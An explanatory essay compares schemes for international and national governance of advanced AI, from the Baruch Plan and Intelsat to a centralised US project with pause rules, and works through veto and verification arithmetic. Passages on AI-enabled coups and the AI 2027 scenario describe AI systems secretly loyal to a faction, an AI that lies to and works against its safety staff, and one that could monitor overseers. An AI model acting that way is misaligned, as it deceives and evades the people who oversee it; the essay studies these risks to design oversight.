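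The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, proposed that an international authority own or manage the uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Any such plant outside the authority would then break the rules, whatever its owner said it was for. The report rejected a plan in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. The same uranium and many of the same plants could serve a power station or a weapon, so inspectors would have had to guess what each government intended.

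The authority would also spread its plants across several countries. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but everyone would know, and other countries would have plants of their own and some time to respond.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The US would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto.

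In December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while only the US had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the US would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Giving up the veto also meant much more to the Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes. But Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in 1945 and might have rejected even a fairer plan if it stopped that programme.

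Control of AI would be harder to check than control of nuclear material in at least one way. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a data centre holds no physical trace of whether its computations were allowed.

### A world monopoly

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed something close to the Acheson–Lilienthal idea for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Their consortium, MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, but would not restrict narrower AI systems, and would share the benefits among themselves.

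If huge training runs outside the consortium were completely banned, inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether a company's run was safe. Public ownership of uranium mines has the same appeal. A ban would also remove the unilateralist's curse among developers, since only one developer would be left.

Hausenloy and his co-authors chose not to address whether a ban was politically feasible or which laws would enforce it. The 1946 negotiations failed over these same questions. A country that expected to be outvoted inside MAGIC would have a strong reason to stay out, and the proposal offers it little reason to join except a share of the benefits.

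### CERN as a model

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in the 1950s. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, though richer members pay more. Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a public laboratory with enough computing power for academics, while others want an international project to build the most capable systems.

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and their colleagues described a more limited version in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would bring researchers together to work on AI safety and give them access to companies' models. The paper warned that this might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were most needed.

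Many governments have jointly funded and managed CERN's expensive machines for decades. But CERN never had to stop anyone from doing physics elsewhere, and both superpowers built their own accelerators. Its founding agreement requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. A laboratory that trained dangerous models would have to keep some of its work secret, and its members' armed forces would be interested in that work. The CERN model therefore suits shared safety research much better than it suits a project that has to restrain its own members.

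### Intelsat and weighted votes

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed a less familiar precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and managed the first global system of communications satellites. The US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set it up in 1964. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

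Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5%.

Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US couldn't win such a vote without at least one European country. If members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could just meet. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

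A veto that expires would be risky in an AI project because the leading country could wait for it to lapse and then train a model that its partners thought unsafe. Making permission to train expire unless members renew it would be more cautious, but probably much less attractive to the US.

Intelsat met its founders' goals, covering every inhabited continent by 1969 while a Soviet rival stayed small. Forethought also notes that the US chose to share control without much pressure from its allies, mostly because a shared system would win more goodwill in developing countries than an American one. This is an encouraging sign that a leading country can give up some control voluntarily.

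But the arrangement depended on the allies having no alternative. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they couldn't. As other countries gained the technology, the US lost its dominant position. New agreements in 1973 capped its vote at 40% and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic and then regional competitors followed, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A rival satellite network mostly lowered the price of phone calls, but a breakaway AI project could undo the safety of the whole arrangement.

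In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill (2026) later sketched an AI project based on Intelsat. He thought most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He suggested a small group of founding democracies, with the US holding 52% of the votes. He shared the note as work in progress and did not plan to continue the research.

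With 52% of the votes, the US would win every decision that needs only a simple majority. Restraint on the US has to come from decisions that need a larger majority, or from MacAskill's other suggestion of spreading physical control of the computers and trained models among the members. Partners who hold some of the hardware can refuse to run a system even if their votes are ignored.

### A single project under the US government

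Hastings-Woodhouse considered what would make a project safer if the US government took over AGI development itself. She took no position on whether it should. Her summary promises four priorities but describes only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI systems, keep open the option of giving up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. She then recommends seven safety features:

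1. Technical staff report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders quickly, at regular intervals and whenever training grows by a set amount. Staff who disagree with a decision can take it to a panel, anonymously if they wish.
2. The project sets limits beyond which work must stop, and any member of the technical staff can have a training run halted.
3. A board of technical experts must approve the most dangerous steps.
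4. An internal audit team checks whether staff follow the rules and whether the rules work, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitical division tracks foreign AI projects and prepares for crises such as a threat of war or the theft of a model.
6. Another project, which could sit outside the main one, develops ways to verify an international agreement.
7. A plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems get and how much they can speed up the work.

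Under the emergency procedure, a worried engineer would contact one designated person, who would stop the run. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the pause in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same person, because the data centres would have no outside connection.

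The rules would make stopping much easier than continuing. A single engineer could stop a run for an hour, but restarting it after a serious pause would require a supermajority of the board. The project would also need a supermajority before starting training, moving to the later stages of training, or using the model internally, and each time it gave the model more access.

Requiring repeated votes can block even a safe model. Suppose the board has five members, four must approve each time, and a model faces four votes. If each member is independently right 70% of the time, a safe model passes any one vote about 53% of the time and all four about 8% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, it passes all four about 71% of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that there would probably be pauses, because nobody yet knows how to make a watertight safety case for very advanced AI.

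She would base the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, so Congress would have to pass a law to give the AI board binding power. She would also limit the AI board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, although she admits the two are hard to separate.

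Here is how the main plans compare:

| Plan | Who votes | What needs consent | What happens if someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | States, with no veto over punishment | Mining uranium and making bomb material | Punishment by the UN |
| MAGIC | Member states, by rules still to be written | All advanced AI development | Members ban the work, by means still to be decided |
| CERN | Each member state equally | The laboratory's own programme and budget | The member can leave and build its own machine |
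| Intelsat in 1964 | Member states in proportion to use | Fourteen kinds of important decision | The agreement disallows regional systems |
| Centralised US project | Technical experts, probably chosen by the president | Large training runs and risky internal uses | The board relies on an act of Congress |

The American plan has the clearest rules because only one government has to accept them. Relying on one government is also a weakness, because a president who wanted to ignore the board could try to replace its members or dare Congress to act. Hastings-Woodhouse says the project should prepare for a group of insiders trying to seize power, but leaves the wider danger of concentrated power for others to study.

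### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who seize or keep power illegally have always needed many others to help them, including soldiers, officials and police.
2. Those people can refuse, which protects everyone else.
3. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a leader might no longer need them.
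4. The AI systems might be loyal to that leader, either openly or because somebody had secretly trained them to be.
5. A few people at the leading project might also have abilities that nobody else could match, such as much better hacking or military planning.
6. A small group could therefore take over even a well-established democracy.

The second step has some good historical support. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take control of the government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A force of obedient machines might have carried out the order.

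The fourth step is less certain, because it requires somebody to have solved a good part of the alignment problem. A group that can't make its AI systems do what it wants can't rely on them in a coup. Progress on alignment therefore reduces the risk of losing control to AI but may increase the risk that a few people use AI to control everyone else, so an oversight body that considers only technical safety isn't enough.

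Davidson and his co-authors want several parties to check each other. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts would look for secret loyalties. No one could direct the most capable systems alone. Several independent bodies, such as different branches of government, would have access to advanced AI, so that none could easily outwit the rest. Governments would buy AI systems from more than one supplier, especially for their armed forces.

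These checks require relatively little of each party. A legislator with her own AI adviser only has to notice when someone is trying to bypass her, which she has good reason to object to. She doesn't have to judge whether a new model is safe to train. But the checks need to be in place early, because a group that already has a large advantage can refuse to share it.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

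*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story in which one committee faces both dangers. OpenBrain, an invented American company, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does most of that research and also runs the company's cybersecurity. Safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but the company's leaders hesitate because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

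A whistleblower then gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. In response to the outcry, the government uses its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government officials. The committee also helps to manage OpenBrain, so it isn't strictly an oversight body.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, suggests more safety training and better monitoring while the work goes on at almost full speed. The summary of *AI 2027* adds that the people making the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

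The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

Slowing down gives the researchers time to prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and they shut it down. The government then merges the leading American projects. By this point the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the rules the AI follows. Each member can also read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one member to plot against the rest.

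This protects the members from each other much more than it protects everyone else. The AI ends up serving the committee, which gains power over humanity's future and happens to use it fairly well. *AI 202x*, a response to the scenario, quotes a passage in which the members wonder whether there should be safeguards against their own committee becoming too power-hungry, but by then nobody outside the committee can insist on any.

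Kokotajlo and his colleagues decided how the committee voted, and they wrote both endings from the same starting point. Their scenario illustrates how events might unfold, but the 6–4 vote is no evidence that a real committee would slow down or come close to doing so. They also warn that the slowdown ending isn't what they recommend.

The story is still useful for finding weaknesses in a design. The committee exists only because somebody leaked a memo, so a plan for an oversight body should say how staff can reach it without going to a newspaper. At least half the committee's members might lose power by voting to stop, so an oversight body should include people who wouldn't. The system under review handles the company's security, so members would need a way to meet and give orders that it couldn't monitor.

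The size of OpenBrain's lead in the story also matters. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. A committee with authority over one company would have even less time in that scenario, and slowing that company might only change which company reached the dangerous point first.

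### What happens in the games

Kokotajlo and his colleagues based their scenario partly on about 25 tabletop exercises they had run, in which people play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and respond to each other's moves. Unlike characters in a story, players can do things that the designer of the exercise didn't expect.

The best-documented game of this kind is probably *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and technology companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and others, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great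 deal because a team could undo a rival's lead by stealing its work. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

These findings are facilitators' impressions of recurring themes, not measured effects. Nobody ran a controlled comparison of games with and without a veto for every team, so the games can't show whether a veto prevents disasters. The game's designers also decided how fast AI would advance and how dangerous it would be, and players who expect an AI race may start one.

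The strain on agreements in these games still matters, because players have no voters, armies or investors to answer to and should find it easier than a real government to keep a promise. Researchers could run a stronger test by giving many groups of experienced officials the same crisis, varying only the voting rule, and counting how often the groups deadlocked, cheated or walked out.

### How many parties should hold a veto

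Giving more parties a veto makes it harder for anyone to seize control of a project, because plotters need more parties to join them, but it also makes it harder to agree on anything. To see how quickly each effect grows, suppose each party independently has a 20% chance of joining an attempt to seize power and a 90% chance of approving a safe and useful step. These figures are only illustrative.

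| Parties that must agree | Chance that enough parties join a seizure | Chance that a safe step fails |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 20% | 10% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 27% |
| All of five | 0.03% | 41% |
| All of ten | Under 0.001% | 65% |
| Any four of five | 0.7% | 8% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 1% |

The first few vetoes provide most of the protection against a seizure. Giving three parties a veto instead of one reduces the chance of a seizure by more than 19 percentage points. Going from three parties to ten reduces it by less than one more point, but raises the chance of blocking a safe step from 27% to 65%.

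Requiring approval from any four of five parties protects against a seizure about as well as requiring it from all of three, and it blocks far fewer safe steps. A supermajority of a slightly larger group therefore looks better than a veto for everyone in a small one. But under this rule, four parties can overrule the fifth. The Soviet Union feared this in 1946, and a country that can build its own AI may prefer to leave.

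Another risk is that a member leaves and starts its own project. If each member has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three members and 40% with ten. But keeping the group small doesn't remove the danger of rival projects, because countries that never joined can have their own too. Some countries could join and share the benefits without getting a veto, as most members of Intelsat did after it grew.

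The parties also have to be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all secretly answer to the same leader and would act as one. The chance of a seizure under the four-of-five rule then rises from 0.7% to about 2.6%, and adding more parties can't bring it below 2%. A committee of 20 people whom a president can dismiss may therefore offer less protection than three institutions that the president can't control.

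A vote also restrains only people who can't act without it. If one country holds the trained model and all the chips, it can ignore the result. Acheson and Lilienthal proposed spreading the plants among countries. A modern version might divide the computers among several countries, or build controls into the chips to block forbidden computations. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that about 18 months of concentrated work could produce good prototypes of such chips, but also a RAND report's forecast that the technology would take several years to develop and deploy.

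Even good controls would probably miss some hidden computers. According to *AI 2027*, a secret cluster with 5% of the previous computing power could do research at only about 5% of the previous speed. An agreement could survive that for a while, particularly if the permitted projects kept advancing slowly, but under a complete halt the secret project would eventually get ahead.

### One project or several

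Supporters of a single project can point out that only it could stop without being overtaken, at least by anyone covered by the ban on competing projects. Competing companies each have a reason to cut corners, and can justify it by saying that a rival would be worse. A single project could set one standard for when to pause, and would have only one set of models to protect from theft. It would also need only one oversight body, so the best specialists wouldn't be scattered across half a dozen companies. If alignment turns out to be very hard, the months or years a monopoly could spend on it might determine whether anyone survives.

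Supporters of having several projects can answer that rivals are the main protection against a project's own leaders. Rivals can expose each other's mistakes, hire each other's whistleblowers and offer the public an AI system that the government doesn't control. If one project trains a system with a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty, other projects' systems may be able to detect it. Hadshar and Davidson weighed these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed centralising. They thought it would concentrate power, and they weren't sure that it would slow the race or improve security. China might respond to a single American project by racing harder.

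The choice depends partly on which danger is greater. People who think AI systems will probably escape human control should want a project that can stop, even if that makes the balance of power somewhat worse, while those who think alignment will be fairly easy should worry more about whom the systems will obey.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes what they think should happen. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the US and China make a verified deal to ban runaway growth in AI abilities, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would advance slowly under the plan. No single company or country would have a monopoly, and none would have to stop alone.

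This would have most of the advantages of both arrangements if it worked, but that depends almost entirely on verification. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats consider an "Intelsat for AGI", a "CERN for AI" and a body of inspectors, but choose none of them. Their engineers think the technical checks could work, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to appear to give in.

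Governments can try to reduce that distrust before they have a treaty. In 1988, the US and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment to develop and test ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions, while they were still competing to build weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests similar cooperation on AI. The US and China could start with one data centre each, let the other side's engineers try to tell permitted training from forbidden training, and measure how often the engineers were wrong.
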